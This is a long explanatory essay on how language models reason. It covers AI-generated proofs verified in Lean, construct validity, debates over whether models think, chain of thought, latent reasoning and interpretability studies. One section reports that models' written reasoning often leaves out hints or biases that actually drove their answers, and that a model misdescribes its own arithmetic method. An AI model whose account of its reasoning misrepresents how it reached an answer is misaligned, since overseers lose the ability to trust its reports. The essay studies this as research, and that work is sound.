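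This was one of a series of results, and it came in August 2026. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about equations built from polynomials (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The question had been open since 1939, and others had verified the answer by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

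Recall cannot explain a proof like this, because there was no known proof to recall. Nor can fluent writing that misleads a reader, because the judge was not a reader. The Lean and Mathlib communities made four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and not an easier one under the same name.
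4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have correctness proofs of their own, which take set theory for granted and show that no false proof can get past them.

In mathematics, models have sometimes been better at finding results than at explaining them. In August, Alpöge announced a result about six-dimensional spheres with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quoted the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "poorly written".

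Trial and error surely plays some part in how a model finds proofs, but generating huge numbers of attempts and keeping whatever the checker accepts would not be enough. A checker can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it leads anywhere useful. If ten valid steps were possible at each point and only one led towards the proof, there would be 10²⁰ ways to take 20 steps, far too many to try blindly. The model, or the person guiding it, must be good at picking promising steps.

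The checks show little about how the model found the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that on a first look the argument draws on the full power of several modern areas of number theory. Much of it may therefore be known theorems combined in a new way, which is also how mathematicians usually work. A written explanation might not show how the model found the proof either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a study that found the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one.

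How much of the work people did is also hard to determine, and it varied a lot. Alpöge guided Claude for months and chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, but Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge had mastered. OpenAI's September proof used a method called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October took a single prompt each. The August request to Claude contained almost no mathematics, so although the result built on earlier mathematicians' ideas, it is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without expert direction.

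### What a test measures in a model

A test is valid if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Chess is the classic example. To play it well, people have to plan and recognise promising positions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing except play chess. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the recent work on fluids, calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison recognises the machine's success, but Deep Blue also showed that a machine can succeed at a task without the general abilities that people bring to it.

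Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has examined the same problem in tests of false belief. In 2023 Trott and colleagues gave short stories to people and to GPT-3, an early language model. In a story of this kind, Ben puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna then moves it to a basket. The story ends with "Ben goes to get the book from the". A reader who keeps track of what Ben knows should expect "box", or "basket" in a version where Ben sees the move. Trott describes the results as mixed in Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (2025). The model was somewhat sensitive to what the characters believed, but less so than most of the people.

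Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret. Stories like this have been standard in psychology for decades, so a model's training data probably includes many of them, along with the right answers. In 2023, Tomer Ullman tested a version of GPT-3.5 on altered stories. In the usual version of one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", which they have never seen before, and should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. The model still predicted that the person would believe the label, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

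Trott uses the term "differential construct validity" for the possibility that one task measures different things in people and in models. Researchers face a similar problem with animals, but animals, unlike models, share much of their biology with people, which gives some reason to expect similar behaviour to have similar causes. Failures need to be interpreted as cautiously as successes. Apple's puzzles may have measured accuracy over long lists more than planning, just as a test with spoken instructions may measure comprehension rather than reasoning in someone with aphasia.

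Researchers can partly check a test's validity by finding out what else its scores predict. A person who can prove new theorems almost certainly also knows that a ball will roll off a sloping table, but Anna Ivanova reported at the same symposium as Trott that language models had consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge. A high score in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

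The problem affects the proofs much less than the false-belief tests. Psychologists care about the story of Ben's book because it is supposed to indicate how well someone understands people in ordinary life. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is direct evidence that the system can prove hard theorems.

### Whether language models could be irrational thinkers

Some philosophers doubt that impressive output could ever settle whether a model thinks. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from the nature of rationality:

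1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Being rational here means drawing mostly correct inferences, where the thinker's existing beliefs entail or support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend step 1 by saying that if someone's beliefs never supported their conclusions, it would be better to assume that they were not thinking at all. They defend step 2 by saying that a model's evidence would only ever concern patterns in text. It would conclude that Paris is in France because "France" often follows "Paris is in", which confuses a fact about words with a fact about a city.

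Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject step 1. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework concludes that the pupil reasoned badly, not that the pupil didn't reason. If models always drew bad inferences, they would still be thinking, but irrationally.

Step 2 is also hard to defend, because what many people write is often good evidence about the world. Most people know that Paris is in France only because someone told them. The recent Lean proofs are a further problem for step 2. Each conclusion in a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules for symbols, so a system with information only about symbols would have exactly the right evidence for its next line. Stoljar and Zhang allow that a model might reason correctly about tokens, but not about the world. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's internal states represent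 only text, and the representation of the board that researchers found inside the Othello network is evidence against that claim. The argument fails as an argument about rationality, although the question of what a model's states are about remains open.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association rather than by reasoning, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. Associations do not respond to reasons. Someone who got sick from eating a poisoned fish may feel ill at the smell of that kind of fish for years, despite knowing that the poison was to blame. Associations weaken through repeated exposure to one thing without the other (extinction) or through pairing one of them with something of the opposite value (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues therefore propose classifying a mental step as associative if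 only these two methods can directly change it.

They then consider ways of changing a model. Further training on text works like extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after being trained on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on people's ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an answer. Choosing tokens more randomly does not target any particular step.

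If someone tells a model in a conversation that y is 3, 5 and 7 when x is 1, 2 and 3, it will answer that y is 9 when x is 4. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like association. But they argue that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, which do not change during a conversation. If so, what the user writes cannot become a belief, and therefore cannot be the model's reason for anything.

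This is too strict, because a thought can serve as a reason without being stored for long. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might work out that 17 × 20 is 340, hold that in mind for a few seconds, then add 68 to get 408. The 340 is a reason for the answer even if the person forgets it at once. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, and a model's temporary activations could play the same role. A model writing a proof can run a proof checker and replace a step that fails without any change to its weights.

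How a system learned something also doesn't show how it now works. A child who learns long division through a teacher's marks and corrections still ends up following a method. Similarly, training by reward might leave a network with a procedure and not just a set of associations.

The mathematical results do not strictly refute the association view. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that involves inference without itself making the inference. The human visual system infers how far away things are, for example, but the person just sees them at that distance. A model could similarly contain inferential processes without itself making inferences. But even on this account, inference occurs somewhere in the system, which is all that the definition of thought as reasoning, without consciousness, requires.

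Association alone would also have trouble producing the proofs. A link between two ideas does not distinguish "every square is a rectangle" from "every rectangle is a square", and a proof that confused the two would fail. Defenders of the view could extend "association" to cover whatever a trained network does, including distinguishing such statements. The philosopher Cameron Buckner already treats inference as a refined kind of association. But under that broader definition, a system that only associates could also reason.

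## Why writing out intermediate steps helps language models

Language models solve many more problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. This is due more to how the network is built than to language.

### A fixed number of layers for each token

A language model runs every token through the same stack of layers, no matter how hard the next token is to predict. Each layer can only use what the layers below it have computed for the current and earlier tokens, so information only moves up the stack. If a problem takes 100 steps that each depend on the one before, the model may run out of layers before it finishes them.

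A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result. The token that comes out of the last layer goes back into the first, so the next pass can start from that result. Suppose five cards lie in a row and a model has to follow instructions for rearranging them.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Starting position) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third cards | C B A D E |
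| Move the last card to the front | E C B A D |
| Swap the second and fifth cards | E D B A C |

A model that writes the new row after each instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time to a row it can read. With 100 instructions, it does this 100 times. A model that must immediately name the fourth card has to combine all the instructions within its layers. It could combine them in pairs, and then combine the pairs, but a longer list would need more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same. A running total is easier to compute all at once, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and attention can combine many of them in one layer.

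In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on both kinds of problem. On rearrangements of five items, models without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than chance. Models that wrote out steps could solve the problems. The steps might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. These models could add up lists of moderate length, but on the rearrangements they still did little better than chance.

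The number of steps matters too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that taking a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length (about ten for 1,000 tokens) adds little to what a transformer can compute. With a number proportional to the length, a transformer can keep track of anything that has a fixed set of possible states, such as the row of cards. These proofs concern idealised models, and some rely on widely believed conjectures. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

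### How rewards lengthened the chains

Researchers first got models to write out steps by showing them worked examples or adding "let's think step by step" to the question. Training models with rewards for correct answers makes such prompting largely unnecessary. If attempts that include checking a calculation are right more often, this training makes checking more likely, even though it doesn't reward checking directly.

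In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards, without first showing it any worked solutions. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME questions rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, while its typical answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Some of the extra length was probably useless. Zichen Liu and colleagues showed later that year that DeepSeek's training method penalised each token of a wrong answer less if the answer was long, which encouraged long wrong answers.

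### Whether the steps have to be words

If written steps help by storing results, it may not matter that they are in language. One test is to replace the words with something meaningless. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before answering, and it did no better than when it answered immediately. Dots let a model do more computation before it answers, but they cannot record intermediate results. Later work found that models can learn to use such filler on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel, because no part depends on the result of another.

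Another test is to store the intermediate results in a form other than words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, did this with a method called Coconut. Normally the software uses the list of numbers from the last layer to pick one token, then discards the rest of the information in the list. GPT-2, the model they used, has about 50,000 tokens, so each choice can carry at most about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000). Coconut instead feeds the whole list back in as the next input. The researchers first trained the model on solutions in words, then replaced the first step with these lists, then the first two, and so on. They trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so the lists did not have to encode the sentences they replaced.

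Coconut did better than written steps on logic problems that required searching a network of statements such as "every A is a B" for a path from one term to another. When the researchers made the model switch back to words partway through, they found signs that it had been tracking several paths at once, whereas a written step can follow only one. On school mathematics, Coconut scored about 34%, compared with 43% for written steps and 17% for no steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a later method, CODI, in which a single model is both teacher and student. The model solves problems with written steps and with lists of numbers in their place, and training brings its internal activations in the second case closer to those in the first.

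Hao and colleagues cite brain scans by Fedorenko and others as a reason to let models reason without words. The analogy is suggestive, but they tested GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models that have learned to reason in words don't automatically benefit from reasoning without them. In "soft thinking", the next input is a blend of several tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 60% "add" and 40% "multiply". Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tried this with three models on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. Average scores were 2.3 to 6.4 points lower than when the software picked tokens in the usual way, with some randomness.

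In these experiments, a model's next prediction after receiving a blend was nearly the same as if it had received only the most probable token, and traces of the alternative faded as the calculation moved up through the layers. Adding randomness to the blend raised scores above those for ordinary written steps. Coconut's model had been trained to use its lists of numbers, but these models had not been trained to use blends, which may explain why only Coconut's seemed to explore several paths.

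The language of the intermediate steps also somewhat affects how varied a model's answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made four models write their steps in one of 15 languages and then answer in English. They asked each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times and counted how many answers were really different. One model gave about 4.3 different answers per question with steps in English, and 5.4 on average with steps in other languages. Across the four models, the share of different answers rose by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points, with little loss of quality.

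So words are not a completely neutral form of storage. But the cause may not be grammar or vocabulary, because Danish text also covers different subjects from English text, and steps in Danish may bring those subjects up. The study also doesn't show that the language changes what a model can work out, because its questions had no right answers. R1-Zero often mixed languages within a single chain. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for keeping to one language, its steps became easier to read but its performance fell slightly. The steps evidently don't need to be good prose to be useful. Models use words well because they are trained on so much text, but Coconut shows that a model can learn to use something else.

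### Whether the steps show how a model reached its answer

A chain of thought can improve a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports answers that were inconsistent with the reasoning before them. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

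Even after training with rewards, models often leave information they used out of their written steps. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to some questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written steps 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

In 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small models to solve mazes, pairing each maze with a record of a search for the route. Models trained on records from the wrong mazes did about as well as models trained on the right ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar mazes. Researchers quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) warn that an "aha!" in a chain of thought may not have the function it has for a person. According to The Decoder, the Arizona State team suggests that developers could use whatever steps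 raise accuracy, even if they make no sense to a reader.

Still, models sometimes do depend on the steps they write. A model that can only guess at the row of cards without steps must be relying on the rows it writes when it answers correctly. By contrast, a model could often answer the questions with hints without any steps, so its text could have been a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. A chain of steps is therefore more likely to reflect the model's computation when the problem is too long for its layers to handle alone. Even then, the chain records only the results that pass from one token to the next, not how the model computed them.

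De Varda told MIT News that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its final answer is right, and concluded that the underlying computation is probably abstract and non-linguistic. The errors show that something besides the written text contributed to the answer, but not how much it contributed. Recent models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

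### Effort in models and in people

If writing out steps helps a model solve problems, it should need more steps for harder problems, just as people need more time. De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing how long people took to solve seven kinds of problem with how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both.

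In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) extended the comparison to abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for something. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is better. Arthur gave 160 such questions to 120 people and eight models, and adjusted for question length, since longer questions take more time to read. Unlike syllogisms, these questions have no logical form from which a model could have learned how hard they are.

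In the table, 1 would mean that tokens and human response times match perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Averages for seven kinds of problem, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 |
| Problems of the same kind, DeepSeek-R1 (mean) | 0.57 |
| Abduction, seven models trained to reason | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Abduction, DeepSeek-V3, not trained to reason | 0.20 |

The first figure is the most striking, but it comes from only seven data points, and the seven tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The abduction results are weaker, with even the best model accounting for only about 30% of the variation in people's times after adjusting for length. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not significantly higher than DeepSeek-V3's, so it is unclear how much of the match comes from training with rewards. Thomas Davidson's *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content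 moderation* (2025) found a similar relationship in three models that judged online posts.

People and models also tend to fail on the same questions. In Arthur's study, people were 82.5% accurate on the questions DeepSeek-R1 got right but 47.8% accurate on those it got wrong, when guessing would give 50%. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models were reasoning, since a model that had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right. But if people do no better than chance on a question, it may be faulty, and a faulty question would mislead models too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar errors in everyday reasoning, with a correlation of 0.89 between one model's accuracy and people's across problem categories. Another explanation for shared errors, suggested by the paper's title, is that people often match patterns too.

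Models and people may still solve the problems in different ways. A child and a pocket calculator both need more steps to multiply four-digit numbers than two-digit ones, because the problem is bigger, but they use different methods. Marin Dujmović made this objection to the 2025 study by comparing a bird with a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claimed only that models and people spend more effort on similar problems.

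Other critics, Ivan Vankov and colleagues, suspected that the models had simply learned to write at length, since they produce long chains even for 2 + 2. Hu and Wang (2026) found evidence against this in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Having to carry a digit made people reliably slower when sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words, and the larger of two models showed the same pattern in the number of tokens it used. Hu and Wang also describe an experiment in which models learned to imitate another model's chains without being rewarded for correct answers. The chains looked much the same, but the correlation between their length and the time people took fell from 0.64 to 0.34. So length does reflect something about a problem's difficulty, at least in models trained with rewards.

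The intermediate steps that models write differ clearly from people's reasoning. On one checkerboard puzzle, according to The Decoder, a person found a short argument from the pattern of colours. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing squares one by one and switching between hypotheses before it reached an abstraction.

### The comparison with inner speech

De Varda says the models work through steps "as if they were talking to themselves". The comparison with inner speech works best for memory. Someone who silently repeats "seven" while counting and a model that writes a subtotal both use a word to keep a result available for the next step.

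Putting things into words can also make both people and models perform worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate or describe what they see, such as recognising faces or learning the rules of an artificial grammar from examples. Writing out steps made the models much less accurate on some of these tasks but not on others, probably because people struggle with the others due to limits that models do not share, such as a small working memory.

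The comparison fails when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. Brain activity can loop between areas many times without being put into words, so a person can carry out a long series of mental steps in silence. S.A. and G.S. discovered rules for lists of numbers despite severe aphasia, and some people who report little inner speech keep track of a task by tapping their fingers. A standard language model has no such loop within its layers. It has to write out intermediate results when a problem requires more than a certain number of steps that each depend on the last, unless its designers give it another way to feed results back, as Coconut does.

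## What language models compute without writing it down

A language model can take a few steps of reasoning within its layers before it writes anything. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it inferred that Dallas is in Texas or only associated "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". The activations may also show whether the model's unwritten steps are in words or in some other form.

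### Reading activations and changing them

A layer's activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers. A concept is usually represented by a direction, which is a pattern across many of these numbers, rather than by a single number. Researchers can add a direction to the list or subtract it. For example, if the list had only three numbers and the direction for "Texas" were (2, 1, 0), adding it to (1, 1, 5) would give (3, 2, 5).

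Researchers detect a concept by measuring how strongly its pattern is present. But a pattern can indicate something without affecting what happens next, like the needle of a car's fuel gauge. Changing the pattern, as in the Othello study, is a stronger test. If replacing the "Texas" pattern with the "California" pattern makes the model answer "Sacramento", the later layers must depend on something in that pattern. Researchers also need to try other changes of the same size, because almost any large disturbance can alter a network's output.

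### The unwritten middle step

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one thing, such as Texas or capital cities, and traced how the features affected one another. In the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

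They also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". So the model seems to have used both an inference and an association to reach the same answer.

In another experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. The model therefore has concepts that do not belong to any one language, although the shared features were connected more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

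Models also have parts that matter more for one language than another. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), disabling weights that several languages share severely damaged a model's ability to predict text, while disabling weights specific to one language did more selective damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. Only five models showed a clear double dissociation, and the results depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

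A language model's explanation of how it got an answer can differ from the computation it performed. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the sum along one path and found its last digit along another, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a way to find patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. An older method, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for each token. It often produces gibberish when applied to earlier layers, because different layers can represent the same concept in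 different ways.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do:

1. For an activation h at layer ℓ and token position t, calculate how a tiny change to each of its numbers would affect the final layer's numbers, at that position and every later position t′.
2. Average these effects over positions and over 1,000 samples of text. The result is a grid of numbers called J.
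3. To read an activation, multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual final step.

In symbols, with E standing for the average:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], for t′ ≥ t

token scores = W × norm(J(ℓ) × h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the set of weights the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The readout is the set of tokens with the highest scores.

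Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 3 in a text about webs, 2 in a text about insects and 1 in a recipe. The average is 2, so this pattern generally makes the word more likely. If a pattern raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two, its average effect is 0.

The lens yields one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never explains more than 10% of the variation in a layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied, the J-space part contained little interpretable information in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the token the model was about to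 write.

In between, the lens often showed words that appeared in neither the input nor the output. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order.

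### Exchanging one silent word for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these patterns by replacing one with another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unwritten middle step, such replacements produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

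Swapping the two animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the two answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" already contained a trace of "eight", and swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work in the same layers.

The researchers also tested whether changing the parts of an activation outside the J-space would redirect the model's answers just as well. They built patterns for concepts such as China without the lens, by averaging activations from texts that implied the concept. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space, which explained 10 to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they stopped it from affecting the J-space.

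The model can also use one pattern for several purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change, and it worked worst for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its patterns for them may not match those for the number words.

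### What a model can do without the J-space

The most informative experiments compare tasks that use the same fact. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Results were similar across all eight passages.

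A test of line length gave a similar result. The model can break lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the readout. When asked how long the lines of one passage were, it answered "46", and numbers did appear in the readout. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65" but did not affect where it broke lines.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten strongest patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to write, so that the removal would not itself stop the model from saying the answer. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unwritten middle step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less. The table shows the results on other tasks under this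 strongest suppression.

| Scores stayed close to normal | Scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Classifying the sentiment of a text | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Answering multiple-choice exam questions | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

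The model's performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps stored the intermediate results.

Translation and writing sonnets are language tasks, and both suffered, while the model could still answer exam questions. The table therefore does not show a simple division between language and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues instead distinguish automatic processing from flexible processing, which uses a result in whatever way the task requires. They admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever works without it. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks still work without the J-space, so the distinction needs an independent test.

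A more targeted experiment supports the same conclusion. Attention in a transformer uses many components called heads, which each copy certain information from one token to another. The researchers disabled the 1% of heads that best carried J-space patterns. This changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. But the model correctly named a concept they had inserted into its activations only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

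### Replications and outside commentary

"Global workspace" in the study's title refers to a theory about the brain, in which many specialised systems share a small selection of information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written with colleagues, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between the model and the brain. But they note that the model's layers lack the loops of activity that sustain shared information in the brain. They also expect the brain to have cells specialised for sharing information, whereas J-space patterns occupy the same units as everything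 else in the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, and two colleagues tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Their results, in the same collection, were mixed. They reproduced the experiments on intermediate steps in several languages, and found a weak effect when they exchanged a concept that the model was about to name. They could not reproduce the experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic, perhaps because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions with an unwritten middle step, exchanging the final answer worked better than exchanging the middle step. That removes the main reason to think Qwen used the middle step to reach the answer, although Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

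*J-Space* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, applied the lens to a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. When the prompt mentioned an animal that spins webs, "Spiders" was at the top of the readout in three middle layers. The author read the activations but did not change them. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure with GPT-2, a still weaker model. This is weak evidence about larger models, because GPT-2 can do so little reasoning.

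Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives partial access to it. The evidence is strong for the Claude models but patchy for others.

### Units for language and units for reasoning

Neuroscientists find the language network by comparing brain responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast to look for language units in 18 language models, where a unit is one of the numbers in a model's activations. Disabling the units that responded most strongly to sentences severely impaired the models on language tasks, while disabling random units did not. When the researchers used similar contrasts to look for units for reasoning and for understanding other people, the results varied a lot between models.

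A later study suggests that this method is less reliable for reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, five of which could also process images. Disabling the units that responded least to a contrast sometimes did more damage than disabling those that responded most. Units picked out by the mathematics contrast often mattered more for understanding other minds than units picked out by the contrast designed for that ability. A model may therefore not depend on the units that respond most strongly to a task.

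Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. Fedorenko and de Varda were among the researchers. They used pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each neuron a score:

score = (activation for one question − activation for the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

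If a neuron's activation is 2 for one question and 0.5 for the other, and the sensitivity is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same for both questions, or if changing its activation has no effect on the answer.

The researchers did this for 46 tasks in six models and compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. They then disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on others. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

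| Disabled neurons | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the best evidence so far that language models separate language from reasoning, and different kinds of reasoning from one another, somewhat as the brain does, even though nobody built that separation into them. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had only the division between language and everything else. But GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the finer divisions in the larger models.

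But the separation is only partial. Even tasks of the same kind had mostly different top neurons, so these groups are much looser than the word "module" suggests. The results also depend on how many units are disabled. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 0.5% of units most involved in grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for the same number of random units. With 5% of units, the effects were 15.2% and 12.7%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units the researchers chose. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with groups of several sizes up to 5%, but they measured importance differently.

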